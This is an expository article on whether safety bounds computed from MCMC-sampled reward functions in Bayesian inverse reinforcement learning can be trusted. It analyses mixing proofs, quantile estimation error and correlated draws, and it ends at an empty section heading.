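# Can safety bounds computed from sampled reward functions be trusted without convergence checks?

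## How a safety bound is computed from sampled reward functions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called an agent, learns to act so as to collect as much reward as possible. A reward function sets the reward by assigning a number to each situation the agent can be in. Hand-written reward functions often represent what the designer wanted poorly. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead infers the reward function from behaviour, usually from a person's demonstrations of the task or their choices between recorded attempts at it.

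More than one reward function can usually explain the same behaviour. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) gives the example of an expert who keeps steering back to one state. The expert's usual action there leads at random to that same state or to either of two others, so the expert may value any of the three. The paper therefore proposes Bayesian IRL, which keeps a probability distribution over all the candidate reward functions. The distribution after taking the demonstrations into account is the reward posterior.

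A reward posterior lets us state a safety bound, for instance that with 95% probability, a robot's way of doing a task falls short of the best way by no more than a certain amount. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2017) uses the example of a hospital robot that has learned from demonstrations how to lift a patient out of bed. If the bound on its shortfall is too high, the robot can ask for more demonstrations before it handles a patient. Almost nobody can calculate a reward posterior exactly, so in practice a computer draws a sample of reward functions from it and calculates the bound from that sample. If the sample is unrepresentative, the bound can make an unsafe robot look safe.

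### Policies, returns and regret

The standard model of an agent's surroundings is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, a distribution over starting states, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a reward function R. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Following a policy produces a sequence of states and a return, which is the sum of the rewards along the way, with the reward at step t multiplied by γ to the power t. The value of a policy is its expected return:

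$$V_R^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t)\right]$$

The optimal Q-value, written Q*(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. Regret compares a policy with the best possible policy under the same reward function:

$$\text{regret}(\pi, R) = V_R^{*} - V_R^{\pi}$$

Regret, which Brown and Niekum call the expected value difference, is zero when the policy is optimal for R and positive otherwise. Doubling every reward doubles the regret without changing which policy is best, so a regret of 0.9 can't be interpreted without knowing the scale of the rewards. Brown and Niekum write the reward as a weighted sum of features of the state, such as the type of terrain, and fix the scale by making the absolute values of the weights add up to 1.

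### Bayes' rule for rewards

Let D stand for the demonstrations. Bayes' rule combines a prior P(R), the probability of each reward function before anyone has looked at D, with a likelihood P(D | R), the probability of that behaviour if R were the true reward:

$$P(R \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid R)\,P(R)}{P(D)}$$

Assumptions about people enter through the likelihood. For demonstrated actions the usual assumption is a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, who chooses better actions exponentially more often:

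$$P(D \mid R) = \prod_{i} \frac{u(s_i, a_i)}{\sum_{b} u(s_i, b)}, \qquad u(s,a) = e^{\beta Q_R^*(s,a)}$$

Here aᵢ is the i-th demonstrated action, sᵢ is the state in which the demonstrator took it, and b runs over every action available there.

The parameter β (some papers write c or α) sets how reliable the demonstrator is. At β = 0, the demonstrator acts at random. If two actions have Q-values that differ by 1, the demonstrator picks the better one 73% of the time at β = 1 and 99.3% of the time at β = 5.

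For choices between recorded attempts, or trajectories, the common likelihood is the Bradley-Terry model. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, use it in this form, where R(τ) is the total reward along trajectory τ and the product runs over all pairs in which the person preferred τⱼ to τᵢ:

$$P(D \mid R) = \prod_{(i,j)} \frac{e^{\beta R(\tau_j)}}{e^{\beta R(\tau_i)} + e^{\beta R(\tau_j)}}$$

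The two formulas look alike, but the Boltzmann likelihood takes far more computation. It requires the optimal Q-values for every reward function under consideration, which means solving a planning problem for each one. The Bradley-Terry likelihood only requires adding up the rewards along each trajectory.

### Drawing reward functions with a Markov chain

The denominator P(D) is the probability of the data averaged over every possible reward function, and in most problems nobody can compute it. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) avoids the need to. It is a random walk, called a chain, through the space of reward functions, built so that in the long run it visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. The basic version is the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm. Fearnhead, Nemeth and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Monte Carlo for Bayesian Learning*, describe a step of the following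 kind from a current reward function R:

1. Propose a new reward function R′ from a proposal distribution q(R′ | R), for example by adding a little random noise to R.
2. Compute the acceptance probability

$$\min\left(1,\; \frac{P(R' \mid D)\, q(R \mid R')}{P(R \mid D)\, q(R' \mid R)}\right)$$

3. Move to R′ with that probability. Otherwise stay put and record R again.

P(D) cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio. The q terms also cancel if the sampler is as likely to propose a move from R to R′ as the reverse.

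To illustrate the rule, suppose two reward functions, A and B, have equal prior probability, and there are three demonstrated actions. Each demonstrated action has a Q-value 1 higher than its only alternative under A, and 1 lower under B. With β = 1, the demonstrations are e³, or about 20, times more likely under A. A chain at B therefore accepts every proposed move to A, while a chain at A accepts a proposed move to B about one time in 20. Over a long run, the chain spends about 20 steps at A for each step at B, which matches the ratio of their posterior probabilities.

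Real runs are finite and start at an arbitrary point. Fearnhead and colleagues illustrate the consequences with a chain whose target is a standard normal distribution, almost all of which lies between −3 and 3. Started at 20 with small steps, the chain took roughly 300 of its 1,000 steps to reach that range. Analysts discard this opening stretch as burn-in. After that, the concern is mixing, meaning how quickly the chain moves around the whole distribution. A high acceptance rate is not evidence of good sampling. In the same illustration, a chain with a step scale of 0.2 accepted 88% of proposals but moved slowly. With a scale of 20, it accepted 6% and stayed in place most of the time. It explored well with a scale of 2, accepting about half.

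Successive draws resemble each other because the steps are small and a rejected proposal repeats the old value. Some analysts therefore thin the chain, keeping only every k-th step. Brown and Niekum ran 10,000 steps in their grid-world experiments, dropped the first 100 and kept every 20th, which left 495 reward functions. Thinning makes the retained draws less alike but discards information. According to *lecture 18* of a university course in computational statistics, it makes estimates noisier and is usually unnecessary unless memory or computation is limited. Thinning does not fix a chain that has not converged. In *A differentiable PCA-GPR surrogate framework for full-transient Bayesian inverse uncertainty quantification* (2026), which concerns models of nuclear reactor systems, the full chains had to meet precision criteria before they were thinned to a compact sample.

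The effective sample size (ESS) expresses how much the resemblance between draws costs. Let ρₖ be the autocorrelation at lag k, the correlation between a quantity at one step of the chain and the same quantity k steps later. The integrated autocorrelation time τ and the ESS of n draws are

$$\tau = 1 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \rho_k, \qquad \text{ESS} = \frac{n}{\tau}$$

If the correlation is multiplied by 0.9 at each step, the sum is 9, τ is 19, and 10,000 steps are equivalent to about 526 independent draws. With a factor of 0.99, they are equivalent to about 50. Margossian and Gelman (2023), in *For how many iterations should we run Markov chain Monte Carlo?*, stress that the ESS is specific to each estimate, so the same chain can have a large ESS for the mean and a small one for another quantity. The formula also holds only if the chain has already reached its target distribution. A chain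 that moves easily within one region but never reaches another can still have a high measured ESS.

Effective draws can be slow to produce. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) reports that PolicyWalk, the original Bayesian IRL sampler, took 246 seconds per effective draw in a grid of only 144 states. A hundred effective draws would take nearly seven hours. The paper's own sampler needed less than a second per draw on the same grid, but where no faster sampler is available, it is very tempting to stop early.

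### From draws to a bound

Once the chain has supplied its reward functions, the rest is bookkeeping. Compute the regret of the policy under each sampled reward function, sort the regrets, and read off a quantile. The name for that quantile, value at risk (VaR), comes from finance. For a loss Z with cumulative distribution function F, the VaR at level α is the smallest value that Z stays at or below with probability at least α:

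$$\text{VaR}_\alpha(Z) = \inf\{z : F(z) \geq \alpha\}$$

Suppose a chain has produced ten reward functions, and the policy under test has these regrets (the numbers are invented), in the order of the draws:

0.4, 0.1, 0.9, 0.2, 0.0, 0.3, 2.6, 0.1, 0.5, 0.2

Sorted, they become:

0.0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.9, 2.6

The mean is 0.53. The 0.9-VaR is the ninth value, 0.9, since nine of the ten draws lie at or below it. The 0.95-VaR has to cover more than nine draws out of ten, so it is the tenth value, 2.6. A report based on this sample would state that regret is at most 2.6 with 95% probability. (Brown and Niekum add a margin for the limited number of draws by reading off a somewhat higher-ranked value.)

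VaR does not reflect how large the regrets beyond the quantile are. In the example, the 0.8-VaR is 0.5, and it would still be 0.5 if the largest regret were 26 instead of 2.6. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) does reflect their size, because it is the average regret in the worst 1 − α fraction of cases. *Worst-Case Bayesian CVaR Regret Bounds for Episodic Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses the same definition. At level 0.8, CVaR is the average of the two largest regrets, 0.9 and 2.6, which is 1.75. If the largest regret were 26, it would be 13.45.

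Two sign conventions are in use, and they are easy to confuse. Brown and Niekum bound a loss by taking an upper quantile, such as the 0.95-VaR of regret, so a smaller number means a safer policy. Brown and colleagues bound the return by sorting the sampled returns and taking a lower quantile, the 0.05-VaR, so a larger number means a safer policy. For returns, CVaR is the average of the lowest ones. Flipping the sign of one bound does not give the other, because the best achievable return differs between reward functions. If a reward function makes every policy do badly, a policy can have a very low return and no regret.

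### Four sources of error

First, the model of the demonstrator or the prior can be wrong. Brown and Niekum tested this with demonstrators who had a 20% chance of acting at random at each step. When the sampler assumed a nearly flawless demonstrator (β = 50), the bounds often fell below the true regret. The bounds were highly accurate when β was above 1 and no more than 10. Better sampling would not have fixed the bad bounds, since it would only have reproduced the wrong posterior more precisely.

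The sampler may also have failed to converge to the posterior. The burn-in may have been too short, or the posterior may have several modes (separate regions of high probability) and the chain may have visited only some of them. If the policy has very high regret under the reward functions in an unvisited mode, the list will not include those regrets, and the bound will be too low.

A chain that samples from the correct distribution can still yield too few effective draws. The quantile then varies from run to run by chance.

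The last source of error comes from replacing the posterior with a simpler distribution, as in variational inference, instead of sampling from it directly. The simpler distribution may not be able to match the posterior's shape. In a nine-state grid world, Bajgar and colleagues compared their MCMC samples with AVRIL, a variational method for Bayesian IRL. AVRIL gave much narrower distributions for some states, and it could only produce normal distributions, although the true posterior was strongly skewed in places. Draws from such an approximation can be independent and plentiful, so their effective sample size can be high despite this error.

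A convergence check assesses whether the sampler has reached the posterior. It usually starts several chains from different points and compares them, often with a statistic called R-hat, because chains that still disagree are still affected by where they started. The ESS and the Monte Carlo standard error, which estimates the random error due to finite sampling, help assess whether there are enough draws. None of these tools checks the demonstrator model, the prior or the choice of approximating family.

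Convergence checks can only partly establish whether a chain has reached its target distribution. Margossian and Gelman point out that all the chains may settle in the same mode and agree well with each other, yet give wrong results because none has found another mode. More chains and longer runs make finding it more likely. Margossian and Gelman also note that the draws can be used to estimate their random error, but no good estimator exists for the bias that remains from the starting point.

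### Why the tail is fragile

Every draw contributes to a mean, but a 0.95 quantile depends on where the top 5% of draws begins. With 500 effective draws, 25 lie above that point, and with 50, two or three do. Suppose the chain in the ten-draw example had missed the reward function with regret 2.6 and recorded another regret of 0.3 instead. The median would stay at 0.25, the mean would fall from 0.53 to 0.30, and the 0.95-VaR would fall from 2.6 to 0.9.

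There is a formula for the effect. For N independent draws, the variance of the estimated p-quantile is approximately

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{N f^2}$$

where f is the probability density at the true quantile. The variance of the estimated mean is σ²/N, with σ² the variance of the quantity itself. Sewell and Arakkal (2026), in *bayesics*, divide the first by the second to find how many times more draws the quantile needs for the same precision. In the tail f is small, and the formula squares it and divides by it, so the ratio can become large.

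For a standard normal distribution, the density at the 0.95 quantile is about 0.103, so the 0.95-VaR needs about 4.5 times as many draws as the mean (0.0475/0.103²). Regrets cannot fall below zero and may have a long upper tail, so an exponential distribution may fit them better. With a mean of 1, its variance is 1 and its density at the p-quantile is 1 − p, so the ratio simplifies to p/(1 − p). The 0.95-VaR then needs 19 times as many draws as the mean, and the 0.99-VaR needs 99 times as many.

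Sewell and Arakkal also checked the problem by simulation. They fitted a simple regression to data sets of 25 points 500 times, using the default settings of a popular software package. The package reported a sampling error between 0.0034 and 0.0047 for the mean, but the lower end of the 95% interval had a standard error of 0.0133, roughly three to four times as large. They conclude that an interval can be unreliable even when the chains have converged.

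Correlation between draws makes the quantile estimate less precise. Doss, Flegal and colleagues (2012), in *Markov Chain Monte Carlo Estimation of Quantiles*, showed that for a chain, the term p(1 − p) increases by twice the sum of an indicator's autocovariances over all positive lags. The indicator is 1 when a draw lies at or below the quantile and 0 otherwise. A chain that rarely enters the worst region but stays there for many draws each time therefore provides few independent visits, however many draws it records. For this reason, *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization* (2019) proposes a separate tail ESS.

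How much simulation error matters depends on what the quantile is for. Margossian and Gelman estimated the recovery time from influenza after an outbreak at a British boarding school, and ran the computation five times. With 4,000 draws per run, the median was 1.85 days every time and the 95th percentile was 2.11 or 2.12. With 40 draws per run, the medians ranged from 1.79 to 1.86 and the 95th percentiles from 2.04 to 2.25, a spread three times as wide. They considered even the 40-draw estimates good enough, since medical staff only needed to know that symptoms would probably last about two days. A safety bound needs more precision, because somebody decides whether to deploy the robot based on the tail quantile itself. Yet Doss and colleagues observed that published MCMC estimates of quantiles almost always lack any indication of their simulation error.

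## The 2007 proof that a reward sampler mixes quickly

A proof that a chain mixes quickly would remove the need to check by comparing several chains. Ramachandran and Amir gave such a proof in the paper that introduced Bayesian IRL. They showed that their sampler, PolicyWalk, comes close to the posterior after a number of steps that grows only with the square of the number of states. The guarantee is useful only when the demonstrations barely favour one reward function over another, and it doesn't cover most later samplers, but researchers still cite it as a reason to trust sampled reward functions.

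### How PolicyWalk works

PolicyWalk treats a reward function as a list of N numbers, one for each state, and so as a point in N-dimensional space. It lays a grid with spacing δ over that space and runs Metropolis-Hastings from grid point to grid point:

1. Pick a random grid point R. Find its optimal policy π by policy iteration, a planning algorithm that alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it.
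2. Pick one of R's neighbours on the grid, R′, at random.
3. Compute the Q-values of the old policy π under the new rewards R′.
4. If some action now has a higher Q-value than the one π chooses, π is no longer optimal. In that case, run policy iteration again, starting from π, to get the new optimal policy.
5. Move to R′ with probability min(1, P(R′ | D)/P(R | D)). Otherwise stay at R.
6. Go back to step 2. At the end of the run, return the current R.

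Steps 3 and 4 make the sampler faster than an ordinary grid walk. For a fixed policy, the Q-values are a linear function of the rewards, so they take little computation. When the optimal policy changes, the new one usually differs only slightly from the old one, and a few rounds of policy iteration are enough to find it. This makes each step of the walk faster but doesn't reduce the number of steps, which is what the mixing theorem is about.

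### The theorem and its lemma

Theorem 4 of the paper assumes that each state's reward has a uniform prior between −Rmax and Rmax. It also assumes that Rmax = O(1/N), so the largest allowed reward must shrink at least in proportion to 1/N as the number of states, N, grows. Under these assumptions, PolicyWalk samples the posterior to within an error ε in O(N² log 1/ε) steps. By this formula, reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 only doubles the number of steps. If ε is the largest error in the probability of any event, a safety bound stated to hold with 95% probability would hold with at least 95% − ε probability, apart from the error from using finitely many draws.

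The proof relies on a lemma that Ramachandran and Amir take from Applegate and Kannan, who studied random walks on grids in the early 1990s. Let f be the logarithm of the function to sample from, defined on a cube that extends a distance d on either side of zero in each of N dimensions. The lemma requires a limit L on how steeply f can change, and a number b such that, for any two points x and y and any λ between 0 and 1,

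$$f(\lambda x + (1-\lambda) y) \;\geq\; \lambda f(x) + (1-\lambda) f(y) - b$$

The grid walk then needs at most

$$O\!\left(N^2 d^2 L^2 e^{2b} \log \tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

steps. (The paper writes α and β for L and b, but β already stands for the demonstrator's rationality here.)

When b = 0, the function is log-concave, meaning that between any two points, f never dips below the straight line joining its values there. The normal distribution is an example. *Simulated Tempering Langevin Monte Carlo II* (2018) notes that all log-concave distributions have a single mode. The number b measures how far f may dip below the line. It appears in an exponent because a dip of depth b lowers the probability density by a factor of e^b, and a chain rarely crosses a region of such low probability.

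### Where b comes from

With a uniform prior, Ramachandran and Amir only need to consider the likelihood. They take

$$f(R) = \beta \sum_i Q_R^*(s_i, a_i)$$

where the sum runs over the demonstrated actions. Next they fix an arbitrary policy π and define f_π in the same way, but with the Q-values of π instead of the optimal ones. Two facts about f_π drive the proof. It is linear in the rewards, and it never exceeds f, since no policy beats the optimal one.

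They then bound the gap between the two functions. No reward exceeds Rmax in size, so no Q-value exceeds Rmax/(1 − γ) in size. The paper concludes that f and f_π both lie between −βN·Rmax/(1 − γ) and +βN·Rmax/(1 − γ), and can therefore differ by at most

$$b = \frac{2\beta N R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

The lemma's condition follows in one line:

$$f(\lambda R_1 + (1-\lambda) R_2) \geq f_\pi(\lambda R_1 + (1-\lambda) R_2) = \lambda f_\pi(R_1) + (1-\lambda) f_\pi(R_2) \geq \lambda f(R_1) + (1-\lambda) f(R_2) - b$$

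If Rmax is proportional to 1/N, the N cancels and b is constant. With d of order 1/N and L of order N, the step count is O(N² log 1/ε).

Two details of the proof need correcting. The sum in f has one term per demonstrated action, not one per state, so the N in the formula for b should be m, the number of demonstrated actions. The theorem therefore holds as stated only if m grows no faster than N. The paper also derives L by dividing the largest possible change in f by a distance of order 1/N, but two reward functions can be much closer than that. This second error is harmless because changing every reward by at most some amount changes a Q-value by at most that amount divided by 1 − γ. This gives L = βm/(1 − γ), which has the order the paper needs.

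A more serious limitation is that f is close to log-concave only in a trivial sense. Choi and Kim (2011) proved in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that Q* is a convex function of the reward. A sum of convex functions is also convex, so f curves in the opposite direction from what the lemma requires. It meets the lemma's condition only because b is as large as the difference between f's highest and lowest possible values, and any function meets the condition with a b that large.

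The size of b therefore limits how strongly the demonstrations can favor one reward function over another. If they make one r times as probable as another, b must be at least ln r, so the factor e^(2b) in the step count must be at least r². That factor is at least 400 for r = 20, which is tolerable, but at least a trillion for r = 1,000,000.

### Does rescaling remove the condition?

Ramachandran and Amir write that Rmax = O(1/N) is "not really a restriction" because one can sample small rewards, compute the mean, and then multiply it by a constant. The multiplication changes neither the optimal policy nor the relative sizes of the Q-values.

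This is true of any single reward function, but not of the posterior. The likelihood depends on β times the Q-values. Dividing all rewards by 100 also divides the Q-values by 100, which has the same effect on the likelihood as dividing β by 100, unless β is raised to compensate. The sampler then draws from the posterior for a much less rational demonstrator. In the earlier example, the demonstrations made reward function A about 20 times (e³) as probable as B. With rewards a hundred times smaller and β still equal to 1, the ratio is e^0.03, or about 1.03. Multiplying the draws by 100 afterwards restores their size but not the influence of the demonstrations, so they are still spread out almost as they were under the prior.

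Raising β by the same factor of 100 would preserve the posterior, but it would also undo the gain. With d = Rmax and L = βm/(1 − γ), the lemma's step count is proportional to

$$N^2 \left(\frac{\beta m R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\right)^2 e^{4\beta m R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)}$$

β and Rmax appear only as a product, so the choice of units makes no difference to the guarantee.

To illustrate with numbers that do not come from the paper, take a highly reliable demonstrator with β = 100, a discount factor of 0.9, rewards between −1 and 1, and a single demonstrated action. Then

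$$b = \frac{2 \times 100 \times 1 \times 1}{1 - 0.9} = 2{,}000$$

and the factor e^(2b) is e^4000, a number with more than 1,700 digits. Shrinking the rewards until b = 1 would require Rmax = 0.0005. In the original units, that is equivalent to β = 0.05. Such a demonstrator, choosing between two actions whose Q-values differ by 1, picks the better one only 51% of the time.

The guarantee of at most e^4000 steps is only an upper bound, so it doesn't prove that the chain mixes slowly. There is some reason to hope that it mixes faster, because raising the reward of any state never lowers a Q*-value. This means that f never falls as rewards rise, and a chain can climb to the peak without crossing a dip. Experiments also show that PolicyWalk can work where the theorem doesn't apply. Bajgar and colleagues tested it in a grid of nine states, using a normal prior with a standard deviation of 10,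 which has no upper limit on rewards. They drew a million PolicyWalk samples, because successive ones were so highly correlated, and compared them with 1,000 samples from their own method. A statistical test found no significant difference for any of the nine rewards. That is good evidence for a nine-state problem and a very long run, but it doesn't show how long to run the chain on a larger problem.

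### Likelihoods and samplers outside the proof

Ramachandran and Amir treat the likelihood's normalising constant as fixed and drop it. In the Boltzmann likelihood that later papers use, the denominator depends on the reward function, so it doesn't cancel when the sampler compares R′ with R.

Dropping the denominator changes which reward functions the sampler favours. Choi and Kim point out that any policy is optimal under a constant reward, so no demonstration can favour a reward of 1 in every state over a reward of 0 in every state. The full Boltzmann likelihood rates the two equally. Without the denominator, and with the numbers from the illustration above, a single observation makes the first reward e^1000 times as probable as the second, because its Q-values are 10 instead of 0.

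Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, criticised this exponential term as an "ad hoc choice" and probably the weakest point of the approach. They tried the original method in exploratory experiments but did not examine the mixing theorem. In those experiments, the sampler's starting point was the most important factor, and the method improved only slightly, though consistently, on the initial reward function. Once a chain has run long enough to mix, its results should barely depend on where it started, so the finding suggests that at least some of their runs were too short.

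The proof extends easily to the full Boltzmann likelihood. For each observation, the logarithm of the denominator varies by at most 2β·Rmax/(1 − γ), the same bound as for the term in the numerator. The range of f therefore at most doubles, and so does b. Rapid mixing still follows when β·m·Rmax/(1 − γ) is small, but in the illustration the factor could grow from e^4000 to e^8000. The argument about climbing to the peak no longer applies, because f is now the difference between two convex functions and can have several peaks. Ramachandran and Amir say the posterior in IRL problems is typically multimodal.

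Samplers that fix the length of the reward weights are further from meeting the theorem's conditions. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Trinh, Chen and Brown, 2024) describes the reward as a weighted sum of features and requires the weight vector to have length 1, so the possible weights form the surface of a ball. The lemma compares f at two points with f at the points between them, but those points are not on the surface. For example, the point halfway between the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) is (0.5, 0.5), whose length is only about 0.71. A solid ball would include these points. Fixing the length also fixes the scale of the weights, so the rewards cannot be made smaller as the number of states grows.

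Trinh and colleagues also use the full Boltzmann likelihood, but they justify their sampler by stating that Bayesian IRL has "rapid finite-time mixing guarantees", citing the 2007 paper. Their robot uses the samples to bound its regret and decide when it has enough demonstrations. They add a safety margin for the limited number of samples, but it doesn't cover a chain that has failed to reach the posterior.

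The name PolicyWalk has also been used for a sampler other than the grid walk in the theorem. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports running PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which uses the slope of the posterior to propose distant points. The runs had 100 warm-up steps followed by 200 to 1,000 sampling steps, depending on the environment. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo often moves much faster than a grid walk, but a theorem about the grid walk can't show that 100 warm-up steps are enough. Singh and colleagues (2012), in *Bayesian learning of noisy Markov decision processes*, found that their sampler for the same problem converged well only with an extra step called parameter expansion.

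### Other mixing results

Other results on random walks do not fill the gap. *Log-Sobolev Inequalities and Sampling from Log-Concave Distributions* (Frieze and Kannan, 1999) had already improved the analysis of the same kind of grid walk for distributions that are truly log-concave. Its bound depends on the starting distribution and requires a sufficiently fine grid, for example one with a spacing of order 1/L, whereas the spacing does not appear in Theorem 4. In the illustration L is 1,000, so the spacing would be about 0.001, and each reward would have about 2,000 grid steps between its lowest and highest values. Even on a flat distribution, a random walk needs roughly the square of that number, 4 million moves, to cross the range of a single state's reward.

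*Escaping the Local Minima via Simulated Annealing* (Belloni, Liang and colleagues, 2015) studies functions that are only approximately log-concave. Its hit-and-run sampler picks a random line through the current point and can jump a long way along it. The sampler works on any suitably rounded convex set, and the function may even be discontinuous. But the paper's bound on the number of steps contains the factor e^(6b), which is e^12000 for b = 2,000.

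A more promising approach is to show that the posterior has a favourable shape. In *On the Computational Complexity of MCMC-based Estimators in Large Samples*, Belloni and Chernozhukov (2007) proved that a random walk can be efficient even when the log-likelihood is not concave. In the leading cases, the number of steps needed after burn-in grows only with the square of the number of parameters. The proof assumes that the chain starts where most of the probability lies and that the posterior approaches a normal distribution as data accumulate. Reward posteriors do not generally meet the second condition. Adding the same constant to every state's reward shifts all Q-values equally and leaves the Boltzmann likelihood unchanged, so more demonstrations cannot narrow the posterior in that direction. Fixing the reward of one state would remove this problem, but other reward functions may still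 explain the behaviour equally well.

For distributions with several modes, *Simulated Tempering Langevin Monte Carlo II* combines simulated tempering with a random walk guided by the slope of the distribution. In tempering, the chain switches between the real distribution and flattened versions of it, where it can cross between modes more easily. Lowering β or shrinking the rewards flattens a reward posterior in much the same way. Unlike the 2007 rescaling argument, tempering uses the flattened versions only to help the chain move, and keeps only the draws from the real distribution.

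## Regret bounds from a single chain in grid worlds

Brown and Niekum circulated their regret bound in 2017 and published it in 2018. They ran one chain per problem, with settings such as β = 100 and a discount factor of 0.9. The 2007 theorem guarantees nothing useful for these settings, so the case for the bound depends on their experiments in small grid worlds, where they knew the true reward and could compute the true regret. The results were mostly good, but they are weaker evidence about the chain than they first appear. Trinh and colleagues later used the same kind of bound to let a robot decide when it has seen enough demonstrations, where sampling error does more harm.

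### From sorted regrets to a confidence bound

The plain estimate of the 0.95-VaR from 495 sampled regrets is the 471st smallest, which has only about an even chance of being at least as high as the true quantile. Brown and Niekum therefore use a higher value, chosen so that it is at least as high as the true quantile with 95% confidence.

Let q be the true α-VaR of the regret under the posterior, and let Y₁ ≤ Y₂ ≤ … ≤ Y_N be the sorted regrets. The derivation has three steps:

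1. Each draw falls below q with probability α, by the definition of a quantile. This holds only if the chain has reached the posterior.
2. The number of draws below q then follows a binomial distribution with N trials and success probability α. **This step needs independent draws.**
3. The k-th regret is at least q exactly when no more than k − 1 draws fall below q.

Together they give

$$P(Y_k \geq q) = \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} \binom{N}{i}\alpha^i(1-\alpha)^{N-i}$$

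and the bound is Y_k for the smallest k that makes this sum at least 1 − δ, with δ = 0.05 for 95% confidence. The formula assumes nothing about the shape of the regret distribution. If many draws have a regret of exactly zero, the ties can only make the bound safer.

The bound involves two probabilities. The level α reflects uncertainty about the person's reward function, and 1 − δ reflects randomness in the sampling. With both at 0.95, the claim is that a run of the sampler has at least a 95% chance of producing a number that exceeds the regret with at least 95% posterior probability. Statisticians call such a number an upper tolerance bound. *Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* (Pourmohamad, Richardson and Sansó, 2026) shows that finding one amounts to finding an upper confidence bound for a single quantile. It also assumes independent observations.

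Brown and Niekum's published formula for k is slightly off. Their sum runs up to k instead of k − 1, and after a normal approximation they arrive at

$$k = \left\lceil N\alpha + z\sqrt{N\alpha(1-\alpha)} - \tfrac{1}{2} \right\rceil$$

where z = 1.645 for 95% confidence and the brackets mean rounding up. The last term should be +½. For 495 draws and α = 0.95, Nα is 470.25 and the middle term is 7.98, so the published formula gives 477.73, which rounds up to the 478th value. The corrected one gives the 479th. The exact binomial sum agrees with the correction: the 478th value reaches the true quantile with 93.8% confidence, and the 479th with 96.2%.

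Trinh and colleagues correctly write the sum up to k − 1, but then set k to the number at which the cumulative binomial distribution reaches 0.95, when k should be one higher. With 495 draws, their rule also selects the 478th value at the 0.95 level, where the mistake hardly matters. It matters more further into the tail: at the 0.99 level, their rule selects the 493rd value, which has only 87% confidence, while the 494th would have 96%.

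### What correlated draws do to the confidence

Brown and Niekum kept only every 20th step of their chain to avoid autocorrelation, but they don't report an effective sample size, which would show how well this worked.

Correlation between draws breaks the second step of the derivation. In a converged chain, each draw still has probability α of falling below q, but the draws fall there in runs, and the count varies more than a binomial count. A rough correction replaces N by the effective sample size S in the formula for the spread. The confidence that Y_k reaches the true quantile is then about

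$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{(k-\tfrac{1}{2})/N-\alpha}{\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)/S}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The relevant S is the one for the indicator of falling below the quantile. Applying the formula to Brown and Niekum's published settings gives the following figures, which are not in their paper:

| Effective sample size | Confidence of the 479th value | Value needed for 95% confidence |
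|---|---|---|
| 495 | 96% | 479th |
| 200 | 86% | 484th |
| 100 | 78% | 489th |
| 50 | 71% | none is high enough |

A cruder argument gives nearly the same answer for the last row. Suppose the 495 draws were 50 independent values, each repeated about ten times. The 479th-smallest draw would then be a copy of the second-largest value, which is at or above the 0.95 quantile with 72% confidence.

With so few effective draws, even the largest regret is not a valid 95% bound. The largest of N independent draws falls short of the α-quantile only if all N draws do, which has probability α^N. A bound with 95% confidence therefore requires

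$$1-\alpha^N \geq 0.95$$

This is Wilks' formula, introduced in 1941. Pérot, Le Cocguen and colleagues (2019), in *Sampling strategy and statistical analysis for radioactive waste characterization*, list the minimum number of independent draws as 29 for the 0.90 quantile, 59 for the 0.95 quantile and 299 for the 0.99 quantile. They needed the formula because measuring the hydrogen released by one waste drum took over a month and they had 2,714 drums.

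Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, describe the 59-run minimum as common in the nuclear industry and warn that it tends to overestimate the 95th percentile substantially. A robot with such a bound might ask for demonstrations it doesn't need, which is inefficient but safe. Correlated draws cause the opposite error, because the formula then overstates the confidence that the sample can support.

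An effective sample size of 50 would result if each step of the chain had a correlation of 0.99 with the one before. Whether that was plausible in these grid worlds depends on the chain's acceptance rate, which Brown and Niekum do not report. Their proposals shift weight between each pair of the eight features by 0.01 in a random direction. Each weight takes part in seven pairs, so a proposal typically moves it by about 0.03. If the chain accepted nearly every proposal, a weight would typically move about 0.12 over the 20 steps between retained draws. The absolute weights average 0.125, so successive retained draws could differ a good deal. If the chain accepted one proposal in ten, the movement between retained draws would shrink to about 0.04 and the effective sample size would be far lower.

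Analysts can use the chain itself to estimate the extra variation caused by correlated draws. Doss and colleagues tested a method called batch means, which cuts the chain into consecutive batches and computes the share of draws in each batch that fall below the estimated quantile. The variation between those shares reflects the correlation. The method took 0.37 seconds on a chain of 200,000 steps, so computing time is not an obstacle to using it.

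Even corrected intervals can be too narrow in a short run. Doss and colleagues sampled from Student's t-distributions, whose quantiles they knew, and built nominal 95% intervals by batch means and two other methods. In runs of roughly 1,800 to 2,800 steps, the intervals for the 0.95 quantile contained the true value between 89% and 93% of the time. In runs four times as long, they contained it 93% to 97% of the time. These one-dimensional, single-peaked distributions were easy targets, and Doss and colleagues had tuned the sampler to minimise autocorrelation.

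### Accuracy in 200 random worlds

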